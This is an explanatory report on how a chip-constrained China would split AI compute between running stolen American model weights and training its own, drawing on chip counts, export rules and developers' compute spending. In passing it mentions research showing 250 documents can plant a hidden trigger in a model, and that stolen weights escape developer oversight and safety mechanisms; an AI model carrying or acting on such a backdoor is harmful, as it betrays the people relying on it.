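# How a state short of AI chips would divide them between running stolen models and training its own

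## What is being divided, and why would theft change the division?

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies use specialised chips to develop new models and to run finished ones. China cannot buy as many advanced AI chips as it wants because the United States restricts their sale, so any chip a Chinese company uses for one purpose is unavailable for the other. Stealing a leading American model would change how China divides its chips, because the thief would have a model that someone else had paid to train and would need chips to run it.

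### Weights, training and serving

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, with rules for combining them with whatever a user types in. A 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute, defined weights as the learnable parameters in which a model's core capabilities reside. Developers produce them by training, which starts from weights that do nothing useful. They run enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjust the weights a little at a time so that the output improves. For a leading model, this takes thousands of chips and weeks or months. The final training run, which yields the released model, is only part of the computing required. Developers also use chips beforehand for trial runs, tests of ideas and failed attempts, which together are called experiment compute.

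Serving, or inference, comes after training. The weights stay fixed, and the chips use them to compute an answer to each request. One answer takes almost no computation compared with a training run. But each new answer needs its own computation, so a model that has many users, or that works for hours on a single task, can occupy a great many chips for as long as it stays in use.

Running stolen models and training new ones both use compute, the computing power of AI chips. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or by how many chips are used and for how long. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia.

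A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. Once a country has used a chip-hour to answer questions, it can't use that hour for training. A model's weight file, however, can easily be copied a thousand times. Stealing weights therefore gives the country another model to run but leaves chip-hours as scarce as before. The country's serving share is the fraction of its chips that it uses to run models, and the question is whether theft would raise or lower this share.

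The scarcity results partly from American policy and partly from Chinese policy. Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required a licence to sell China AI chips above certain performance thresholds. It also restricts the machinery for making such chips, which holds back Chinese factories that might otherwise fill the gap. Washington loosened the chip rules in late 2025, but that had changed little by the following spring, according to Andrew Lohn's *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission on 30 April. Lohn, who leads a research team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported that the Commerce Secretary had just told the Senate that China had bought none of the newly permitted chips. Beijing's policy was apparently to build up its own chipmakers, even if that meant shortages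 in the near term. Chinese companies had meanwhile smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of chips, against the wishes of both governments.

### What a thief gets

Whoever steals a model's weights gets a finished product. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls it "immediate, deployable capability" that the holder can run, fine-tune (train somewhat further on new material) and profit from without doing any research first. Fine-tuning also takes chips, though typically far fewer than the original training. The holder also escapes the developer's supervision and some of the model's safety mechanisms, as the Israeli news site ynet noted in *חשש בארה"ב* (2026).

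A thief who steals a model's weights does not also get the code that trained it, the training data, the records of which experiments failed, or the chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish the ability to use a particular model from the capacity to build models, which lies in what they call algorithmic insights, meaning training methods, designs and ways of preparing data. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to improve it. A thief who stole that method before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model it later trained.

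A thief can read some of this know-how off the weights themselves, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that its author describes as hastily written, says the weights reveal the architecture "but not much else". Banerjee makes an exception for a model trained on its developer's internal documents, since the thief could ask it for the company's secrets. A reader replied that current models probably have no such material in their training data and might not give it up anyway. Outsiders cannot settle this. Banerjee also suspects that anyone able to take the weights has probably taken many of the secrets too. That seems right, so it is a simplification to assume that a thief has only the weights.

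What a state steals affects how it would divide its chips. Stolen know-how gives it a reason to train, because know-how is useful only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to act on it. Stolen weights are useful only if the state runs them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count methods for running models efficiently among the insights worth protecting. A thief who has the weights without those methods may need more chips than the original developer did to get the same work out of the model.

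Discussions of "model theft" often group the theft of weights with distillation, which uses chips differently. Just Security, a law and policy site, describes distillation as training a "student" model to reproduce the behaviour of a "teacher". The copier needs only the teacher's answers, not its weights. *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google classes hostile distillation as intellectual property theft through legitimate access routes rather than network intrusion. In distillation, the American company's chips run the teacher and the copier's chips train the student. A thief with stolen weights has to run the original model on its own chips, but does not have to train a student.

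The other way is to download an open-weight model. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* explains that the developer of such a model publishes its weights for anyone to download and run. The effect on chip use is the same as with theft, because the state needs no chips to train the model but still needs them to run it. China hardly needs to steal for this, since Chinese companies now lead in open models, and Lohn put Chinese models generally about half a year behind the American leaders. Theft would therefore add the gap between the best model China can already run and the best one it could steal. Banerjee argues that stolen weights are not worth much if that gap is only a couple of months. A model that its developer has not yet released would be worth a good deal more, particularly if it speeds up AI research.

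### Why China might steal a model, and whether it has

According to Lohn, China until recently had limited reasons to steal American models. American companies are racing to build the most capable systems regardless of cost, while Chinese companies compete for reach by offering free models that are good enough for many purposes and cheaper to develop. China can therefore do without the very best model, and it may distrust a foreign one. Beijing's firewall keeps American AI services out, and Lohn thinks the Communist Party may fear depending on technology that a rival could cut off in a crisis. A model can also carry its designer's worldview or a hidden trigger, and Lohn cited research in which 250 documents were enough to plant such a trigger.

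The main change is in hacking, where the leading models were beginning to offer a tactical advantage by April 2026. An AI system from the company XBow had found more software flaws in 2025 than any human on a leaderboard for such finds. Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, had a model called Mythos that outsiders could not try, and Lohn said China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. The American companies also held thousands of newly found flaws, which made them even more tempting targets. Stolen technology could also help Chinese industry and weaken American companies in their markets.

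Lohn called the incentives mixed, and the part of the argument that has held up worst is the idea that China is content with good-enough models. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling the best American models on an industrial scale to close the gap with them, probably with their government's knowledge. The accusation comes from one side of the rivalry, but if it is even roughly correct, these companies want what the best models can do and will go to some trouble to get it. The intelligence motive has also grown. In early December, ynet reported that the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, had warned that AI companies had made mathematical discoveries that could weaken some existing encryption, although officials saw no immediate or widespread threat.

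These motives call for very different numbers of chips. An intelligence service that wants to find out what a secret model can do needs to run it only a little. Hacking at scale needs more, and equipping an economy needs far more. A government that worries about hidden triggers in a stolen model may keep it away from anything important, however good it is.

As of early December 2026, there is no public confirmation that any state has stolen the weights of a leading model. The September advisory is about distillation. According to Mitchell, Google said in February that it had not observed direct attacks on the most advanced models. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that an intruder broke into an online staff forum at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in early 2023. The intruder appeared to be acting alone, with no government ties, and is not thought to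 have reached any training data or algorithms.

There is better evidence that a theft is possible. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, summarises a Financial Times report of 4 December on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for protecting weights. Level 3 is enough against criminals but not against a capable state. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report. But Anthropic had written in August that its security was not good enough, that its safeguards did not cover the most sophisticated state attacks, and that no leading developer met that standard.

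The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no state has stolen a model. A government that had stolen one would have diplomatic reasons to keep quiet, and a company whose model was stolen might not announce it. OpenAI, for example, told its staff about the 2023 break-in but not the public. It is also possible that no state has succeeded yet. For now, any account of what a thief would do with its chips has to be conditional.

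### Two intuitions

On one view, theft frees chips for training. If the state had planned to spend months of compute training a model roughly as good as the stolen one, it can cancel that run and use the chips for a more ambitious one.

The other view is that theft would move chips from development to serving, because a better model is worth running more. Agencies and companies with access would hand it tasks that the old model botched, and would want to use it more. The extra demand would more likely come from inside the state, from its security services, favoured companies and AI researchers, than from the general public. Banerjee doubts that a state short of chips could undercut the original developer in selling access, and notes that the developer could recognise its own model on the open market, for instance by typing in a secret phrase it had trained the model to respond to.

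Both effects can occur at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has 100,000 identical chips. It serves its existing models on 40,000 and plans to use 30,000 of the others for a 100-day final training run. It then steals a better model and cancels the run, which saves 3 million chip-days. If serving the new model takes an extra 10,000 chips, the saving covers them for 300 days; if it takes an extra 30,000, the saving lasts 100 days. After that, the extra demand continues and takes chips that would have gone to training the next model. A state that could steal each new model would renew the saving every time. Banerjee thinks developers might tighten their security after the first theft and prevent a second, but allows that there could be many thefts.

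Both views also depend on the state using the stolen model in place of one of its own. A government that fears dependence on foreign technology might go ahead with its planned training run anyway. Theft would then free no chips, and any use of the stolen model would add to the state's demand for them.

The example assumes that a single planner controls a fixed pool of interchangeable chips. China's stock actually grows through domestic production and smuggling, and it includes different makes of chip, some of which may be much better at training models than running them, or the reverse. Separate companies also own some of the chips, so when one company cancels a training run, its chips do not automatically become available to the others. These assumptions keep the arithmetic simple, and they can first be tested against figures on China's actual chips.

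## How many AI chips does China have, and can the same chips do both jobs?

Chinese companies could use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. About 1.8 million were inside China, and the rest were in data centres abroad that rent computing to Chinese customers. These figures come from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a count by the analyst Aqib Zakaria for the newsletter ChinaTalk in spring 2026. Zakaria gave a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million for the total and trusted the central figure only to within an order of magnitude. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, so China's share was about 14 per cent.

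Other estimates are close to this. According to *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States. That covers only chips located in China. Zakaria's 1.8 million is 9 per cent of the world total. A reader of ChinaTalk pointed to a speech by a Chinese official, who put the country's AI compute at 1,590 quintillion operations a second at the end of 2025. If the official meant 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 1.6 million H100s. Zakaria took many inputs from Epoch AI, so the agreement between those two is weak evidence. The official figure is more independent, though it is unclear which chips it includes.

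OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That is nearly as much as all of China had within its borders.

### Where the chips came from

Zakaria's count breaks down as follows.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Nvidia H20, H800, A100 |
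| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Nvidia H100, H200, B200 |
| Chinese-made | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | recent Nvidia chips |

China's legal purchases are the best documented. Nvidia sold its A100 there freely until October 2022, then for a year sold the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips. After that it sold the H20, which had much less arithmetic power. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before Washington stopped the sales in April 2025. Because an H20 has about 15 per cent of the arithmetic power of its contemporary, the H200, those chips amount to 224,000 H100-equivalents. Washington lifted the H20 restrictions in July 2025, and Beijing then restricted imports itself.

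The H200 has followed a similar course. On 8 December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of this chip, the most powerful it had cleared for China, as McGuire reported in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Lohn told the commission that China had bought none by late April 2026. Several major internet companies later obtained roughly 10,000 each, according to a Reuters report relayed by Crawford (2026) in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, which suggests a total in the tens of thousands. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026), an article in Singapore's Straits Times, reports that about 600,000 more were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them in. Nvidia has since confirmed that it stopped shipping H200s to China. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so letting in the Hong Kong chips alone would raise Zakaria's count of chips inside China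 by a third.

Chinese companies have turned to Nvidia's workstation chips in the meantime. China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) reports that they have ordered more than two million of the upcoming RTX Pro 5500 for delivery after 2026. The workstation chips they have bought so far suit simpler workloads.

Estimates of smuggling are much less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest depends on what fraction of smuggling becomes public, which could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. A single American indictment over $2.5 billion of servers raised Zakaria's central estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

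Later evidence favours the higher numbers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* describes this gap as consistent with smuggling. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China amount to more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents drew about 1.9 gigawatts. At the same ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, near the top of Epoch AI's range, although the SemiAnalysis figure may include chips that arrived in 2026.

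Huawei made about 700,000 of the 904,000 Chinese-made H100-equivalents, and Alibaba, Cambricon, Baidu, Hygon and several smaller firms made the rest. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips would equal about 880,000 H100s, or less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output. The bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. Huawei has been using foreign memory it stockpiled before the controls tightened, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Using only Chinese-made memory, Huawei might make around a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028.

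Rented chips are the largest and least certain part of China's compute. No American cloud company publishes how much it rents to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* only narrows the amount to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, and the upper bound is closer to what Chinese companies could conceivably get access to than to what they use. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, thinks smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's compute. Zakaria's figures put the share at just over half.

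Much of the computing power that China rents is now in doubt. American rules that took effect on 19 November 2026 forbid data centres outside the United States from providing significant computing power to Chinese clients without a licence from Washington. Before the rules came out, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that Chinese companies' overseas compute would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. Kok and colleagues report that bankers have already paused a $480 million loan for chips at a Malaysian data centre meant to serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and that at least two of Nvidia's server partners have suspended deliveries in South-east Asia.

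A state that had stolen an American model's weights would presumably not load them onto rented machines that belong to Oracle. It could still use rented chips for ordinary work and keep its own for the stolen model, but the November rules make even that harder. The 1.8 million chips in China are therefore probably the more relevant number for running a stolen model.

### How fast the stock is growing

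If China adds chips quickly, a stolen model can run on new chips without taking any from other work. Huawei's expected 2026 output alone would increase the stock inside China by about half. If smuggling also continued at its 2025 pace, the stock would grow by two-thirds to three-quarters over the year. At that rate, it would grow by a tenth of its starting size every two months or so. These are rough estimates from uncertain inputs.

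AI compute is growing faster in the rest of the world. The world's stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Growth in new sales has slowed since the surge of 2023, but Epoch AI still finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is rising about 2.5-fold a year. Forecasts for China have been lower. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites a projection by the market researcher IDC that works out to about 39 per cent a year from the end of 2025 to 2028. IDC's starting point was well below the figure the Chinese official later gave for the same date, so the forecast may be too pessimistic, or IDC and the official may have counted different things.

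A growing supply of chips doesn't remove the choice between training and serving, because new chips used for serving could have been used for training. Demand is also growing faster than supply. Global use of AI, measured in tokens (the words and word-pieces that models read and write), has risen about fivefold a year. Losing access to overseas data centres could also offset much of the growth at home. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, an advisory firm, estimates that these centres supply roughly 30 per cent of Chinese firms' AI compute. If that share is the Institute for Progress's 1 million H100-equivalents, the total at the end of 2026 is about 3.3 million, and losing all the overseas compute would cancel out more than a year of Huawei's production.

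### What the chips are doing now

As far as outsiders can tell, Chinese companies already use most of their active chips for serving. In a companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino added up workloads including chatbots, business use, video generation, recommendation systems and surveillance, and estimated that they would occupy 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. Serving chips sit idle at night, and companies keep some capacity free for busy periods, so Corvino assumed that the chips work 55 per cent of the time, which means that companies need about 431,000 of them.

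To estimate training compute, Corvino started from the 2.8 million chip-hours that the Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and raised the number by half, assuming that Chinese companies understate their compute. Corvino then assumed a number of runs for each developer, added an allowance for experiments, and estimated a total of about 298 million H100-hours a year. If training clusters are active for about four months a year at 80 per cent utilisation, as Corvino assumed, that work requires 128,000 H100-equivalents. By these estimates, serving takes up 77 per cent of the chips in use. OpenAI, by comparison, divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between serving and research and development, according to Epoch AI.

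Corvino calls much of this guesswork. About a third of the serving estimate is recommendation systems, surveillance, military-adjacent work and other uses that a stolen language model would mostly not replace. The two pools add up to only about 558,000 chips. Corvino reached 2.8 million by assuming that just 20 per cent of the country's chips are at work at any moment, with the others in transit, being installed, between runs or in reserve. The total would have been 1.9 million if Corvino had assumed 30 per cent, and 5.6 million at 10 per cent. The match with Zakaria's total therefore confirms little. The serving share is more useful because it doesn't depend on the 20 per cent assumption.

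It also fits what the companies report. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that meeting delivery demands took up most of Qwen's resources. By spring the companies could not keep up with demand. Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) describes an outage of nearly 12 hours at DeepSeek in late March. ByteDance repeatedly restricted access to its Doubao model and switched off one of its phone features over the Spring Festival holiday to save chips. Alibaba suspended non-essential work across departments over the same holiday to free computing power for its AI models, and in April it stopped selling its basic coding package. The start-up Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had cut sales of its coding plan to a fifth of their earlier level. The main cause of the shortage was AI agents, which work through long tasks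 on their own and can use tens or hundreds of times as many tokens as a chat.

The shortage had not eased by autumn. China Money Network put the domestic supply of AI chips for 2026 at 3.5 million units, about a million of them made overseas, against demand for more than five million. In November, Kok and colleagues reported that China's top chipmaker, SMIC, was running at 98 per cent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips. The shortage now affects developing models as well as running them. After the new American rules, Tencent said that a future generation of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop, and Alibaba said that it might scale back its data centre plans.

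Companies in China are turning customers away even though, on Corvino's assumption, four in five of the country's chips are idle. Corvino's estimate may leave out a lot of work, particularly by agents. Some of the idle chips may also be the wrong kind. In July, *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) reported that advanced computing was scarce while some lower- and mid-tier capacity went underused because of incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between owners and users.

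### What each job needs from a chip

A large training run spreads one model over thousands of chips. At each step, the chips process different portions of the data or different parts of the model, then exchange results so that they all continue from the same updated weights. Chips sit idle while they wait for each other's results, so fast links between them matter as much as fast arithmetic. So does mature software, which divides the work and schedules the exchanges to overlap with calculation. Faulty chips also do more damage in training, since one failure can hold up thousands of others.

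Serving a model takes far fewer chips at a time than training one. Each copy of the model has to fit in the memory of the group of chips that runs it, but the groups don't have to wait for each other. In the first stage of serving, prefill, the chips process the user's whole request, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the second, decode, they write the answer one token at a time, and for every token they have to reread the model's weights and the stored record of the conversation from memory. Decoding speed therefore depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory.

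A chip can be good at running models but poor at training them, and the H20 is the clearest example. Nvidia cut its arithmetic speed to satisfy the export rules but gave it a lot of memory bandwidth, and Zakaria thinks it is arguably better than an H100 at serving. H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic, so China's 1.5 million H20s count as just 224,000 H100s. If an H20 can do at least as much serving work as an H100, they are equivalent to at least 1.5 million H100s for serving. China would then have far more hardware for running a stolen model than its total in H100-equivalents suggests, though the H20's advantage is smaller in prefill, when the model processes its input.

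Huawei's chips have a less lopsided design. According to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), its 910C has about three-quarters of the H100's arithmetic speed at 16-bit precision, nearly the same memory bandwidth and more memory. Its links to other chips are about 60 per cent as fast as the H100's. The newer Ascend 950 comes in two versions. The 950PR has cheaper, slower memory and is for prefill, while the 950DT has the scarce high-bandwidth memory and is for work that needs it. Half the chips Huawei will make in 2026 are 950PRs. Huawei is therefore making large numbers of chips for prefill, which is one stage of serving, because high-bandwidth memory is scarce.

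Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. It sells a system that joins 384 chips and plans one with 8,192, whereas Nvidia's standard rack joins 72. The larger Huawei system can't give every pair of chips a full-speed connection, so its performance depends on keeping most traffic between neighbouring chips. Epoch AI thinks this could work well for running models made up of many specialised parts, called experts, because each token uses only a few of them. There is not yet enough evidence from real workloads to show how far Huawei's approach closes the gap with Nvidia.

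Software is the harder problem for training. Nvidia has refined CUDA, the programming system most AI developers use, for well over a decade, while developers describe Huawei's equivalent, CANN, as unstable and poorly documented. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

### Which chips do companies use for what?

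The most direct recent evidence comes from *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), which covers advertisements from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. Wu, Denain and Ho's best guess is that these companies often use domestic chips for serving models but rarely for pre-training large ones. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The exceptions are training small models and post-training, the later stage that turns a pre-trained model into a useful assistant. Z.ai, for instance, trained its image model GLM-Image entirely on domestic chips, but with 16 billion weights it is probably 10 to 100 times smaller than the company's largest models.

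Job advertisements show what skills a company wants, not how many chips of each kind it has, and some don't fit a clean split between chips for training and chips for serving. ByteDance advertised for someone to speed up its main serving system on Nvidia chips, so it was not saving all its Nvidia chips for training. It also wanted people who could train and serve models on Huawei and Cambricon chips. According to SemiAnalysis' earlier analysis, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Western chips still produced most of DeepSeek's output.

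Other evidence supports the claim about pre-training. Blablová and Rahman found that more than 90 per cent of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 had been trained on Western hardware, and that ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for serving and Nvidia chips for training. By July 2026 domestic chips had passed half of China's AI chip market, but Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported that Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models. It seems that China uses Nvidia chips for both jobs, and domestic chips for a good deal of serving but little large-scale pre-training. This could change, because Huawei plans to unveil a new training chip in early 2027, and developers who have no alternative will gradually find and fix the faults in Huawei's software.

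Based on Zakaria's figures, the chips in China that are better for training (A100s, A800s, H800s and smuggled chips) come to roughly 670,000 H100-equivalents. The rest (H20s, a similar AMD chip and Chinese-made chips) come to roughly 1.15 million. Less than the full 670,000 could go into a big training run, because smugglers often sell chips in small lots and Nvidia won't service large clusters of smuggled chips.

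### When a stolen model starts to take chips from training

The example in the previous section treated all 100,000 chips as identical, so it needs correcting. Suppose that 55,000 of the chips can only serve models and that the existing models occupy 40,000 of these, which leaves 15,000 spare. The other 45,000 can both serve and train, and 30,000 of them are due to start the 100-day training run that the state cancels after the theft. If serving the stolen model takes an extra 10,000 chips, they all come from the spare ones and training loses nothing. If it takes an extra 30,000, the spare chips supply half and the other 15,000 have to come from the chips that can also train. The 3 million chip-days saved by cancelling the run would cover those 15,000 chips for 200 days, compared with 100 days in the original example.

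More generally, running a stolen model takes chips from training only to the extent that total serving demand exceeds the capacity of the serving-only chips. While demand stays within that capacity, the state can run the stolen model and still use every chip from the cancelled training run for a new one. A mixed stock therefore supports the view that theft frees chips for training, at least at first. Once demand exceeds that capacity, any additional serving chips must come from those that could train a model.

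China may already be near or past that point. If Corvino is right that training needs only about 128,000 H100-equivalents, most of the 670,000 better chips must be serving models or idle, and ByteDance's advertisement shows that at least one big company serves on Nvidia chips. Companies would be unlikely to ration customers if they had plenty of usable serving chips to spare. But Liang's report of underused lower-tier chips suggests that there is some spare capacity, and a state with a valuable enough model might make the effort to use it.

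That effort could be considerable, because an American developer writes its serving software for the chips it uses, and the thief may not have that software. Engineers would have to adapt the stolen model to Huawei's chips, or to a mixture of chips from several makers. This would probably take them less time than getting a large pre-training run to work on the same hardware, since serving is spread over many small groups of chips and a fault in one group doesn't stop the others. Until they had adapted the model, it would have to run on Nvidia chips and would compete with training for them from the first day.

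Serving-only chips can also help with development. In much of post-training, a model attempts tasks repeatedly and developers adjust its weights according to the results. Producing the attempts is the same work as serving, so chips that can't pre-train a large model can still help improve one. A state that fills these chips with a stolen model therefore loses some capacity to improve its own models, even if its pre-training runs continue as before.

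### Whose chips are they?

China's AI chips are divided among many companies. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu own large data centres, and start-ups rent from them. Wu and colleagues found that Moonshot was hiring someone to procure cloud computing and that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot were all hiring for their own data centres. Kok and colleagues report that start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax are currently the most exposed to the shortage, since they would have to rent from competitors. Blablová and Rahman described an industry split among dozens of developers, with too few domestic chips in any one place to train a leading model.

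China's AI data centres are also small. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Cottier's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026).

Stealing a model frees chips only if a developer that would have trained a similar one cancels its run. If an intelligence agency keeps the stolen weights to itself, no company will do so. If the agency gives them to one company, that company may cancel a run, but its rivals will keep training, perhaps harder than before. Corvino assumed that five major developers each carry out several large runs a year. Sharing the stolen model with all five could make many of those runs unnecessary. But each developer would have to trust the others not to keep training in secret, and every extra copy of the weights makes the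 theft more likely to be discovered.

Pooling chips from several companies is easier for running a model than for training one. The state could send a copy of the model to each company's data centre and direct requests to whichever had room. A single training run across the same sites would have to send its updates over long-distance links, which are much slower than those inside a data centre, unless someone moved the chips to one site. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the Chinese government brings its leading AI companies into one project with a shared site. To do something similar, Beijing would have to take chips from companies that earn money with them, decide whose customers lose service, and find engineers who can run equipment from half a dozen makers as one system.

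Beijing has some of the power needed to do this. It has kept 600,000 H200s out of the country even though companies badly wanted chips. If those H200s are still in Hong Kong, it could admit them on condition that they go to a national project. Alibaba showed over the Spring Festival that a single company can shift computing between departments at short notice. Shifting it between rival companies would be harder, and the underused capacity that Liang describes suggests that China has trouble coordinating even the chips that companies aren't competing for.

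## How much training compute would a stolen model save?

In the examples so far, a state with 100,000 chips cancels a training run that would have occupied 30,000 of them for 100 days. That run would have taken about 8 per cent of the state's chip-time for the year (3 million of 36.5 million chip-days). Real developers rarely disclose how they divide their compute, so it is hard to tell whether they spend a similar share on final training runs.

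### Where a developer's compute goes

Besides experiments, final training runs and serving, developers use compute to make synthetic data, which is training material that existing models write for new ones, such as worked solutions to maths problems.

The best-known breakdown is for OpenAI in 2024. Documents that the company showed to investors, and that American newspapers saw, put the year's spending at $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was one year's portion of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which brings research compute to $2 billion and all research and development (R&D) compute, including training, to $5 billion.

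It then priced the final runs of the models that OpenAI released or announced from about spring 2024 to March 2025. The largest was GPT-4.5, for which it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For the other models, it estimated the compute each run required and converted it into a cost. The final runs cost roughly $500 million in total, or 9.6 per cent of spending on R&D compute. The spending figures are uncertain because the documents dated from September and included a projection for the last quarter. The figures also leave out Microsoft's cost of running OpenAI's models in its own products.

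MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, disclosed their compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the filings to repeat the calculation, and estimated that final runs made up 22.6 per cent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. Denain and Wu matched each year's spending with the models released one quarter later, because a developer pays for computing some months before a release. To estimate the cost of each final run, they divided the number of operations by the speed that chips reach in practice, which they took to be 15 to 35 per cent of the rated speed in pre-training, and multiplied the resulting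 chip-hours by a rental price.

The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video generator, Hailuo 02. MiniMax published too little about the model for a precise estimate, and training it could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2 per cent. That is probably a little too low, because Denain and Wu could not also remove Hailuo's experiments from the total. But a stolen language model wouldn't replace a video generator, so the lower figure is closer to what MiniMax could have cancelled after a theft.

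Denain and Wu caution that they measured spending, and that experiments do less computation per dollar than final training runs because chips sit idle while researchers fix bugs and restart failed jobs. But spending is the better measure for dividing up a stock of chips, because a chip reserved by one researcher is unavailable to everyone else even when it is idle.

In theory, companies behind the frontier should devote a larger share of their R&D compute to final runs, because they can skip many experiments by learning what works from publications, rumours and the leaders' own models. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, fits this pattern. Z.ai doesn't, as its share is close to OpenAI's. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, so they can't show whether the theory is right. But at all three,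 between 77 and 90 per cent of R&D compute went on something other than the final runs of released models.

The division of compute between R&D and serving customers varies more. OpenAI spent nearly three-quarters of its compute on R&D in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

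### Why the AI 2027 forecast gives training 40 per cent

The compute forecast behind the *AI 2027* scenario has a very different breakdown. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated how a leading company, modelled on OpenAI, would use its chips:

| Use | 2024 | 2025 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 35% |
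| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Dean and Epoch AI roughly agree about serving, which Epoch AI puts at 26 per cent of OpenAI's 2024 spending. They disagree about how R&D compute is divided. Dean's figures for 2024 put training runs at about 62 per cent of it, whereas Epoch AI puts final runs at under 10 per cent.

Some of this is a difference in definitions. Dean's row covers attempts to train the next generation of models, whether or not they lead to a release. Epoch AI counts only the run that produced the released version and leaves out the trial runs for it. If OpenAI spent months on a large run and then shelved the result, Dean would count it as training and Epoch AI would count it as an experiment.

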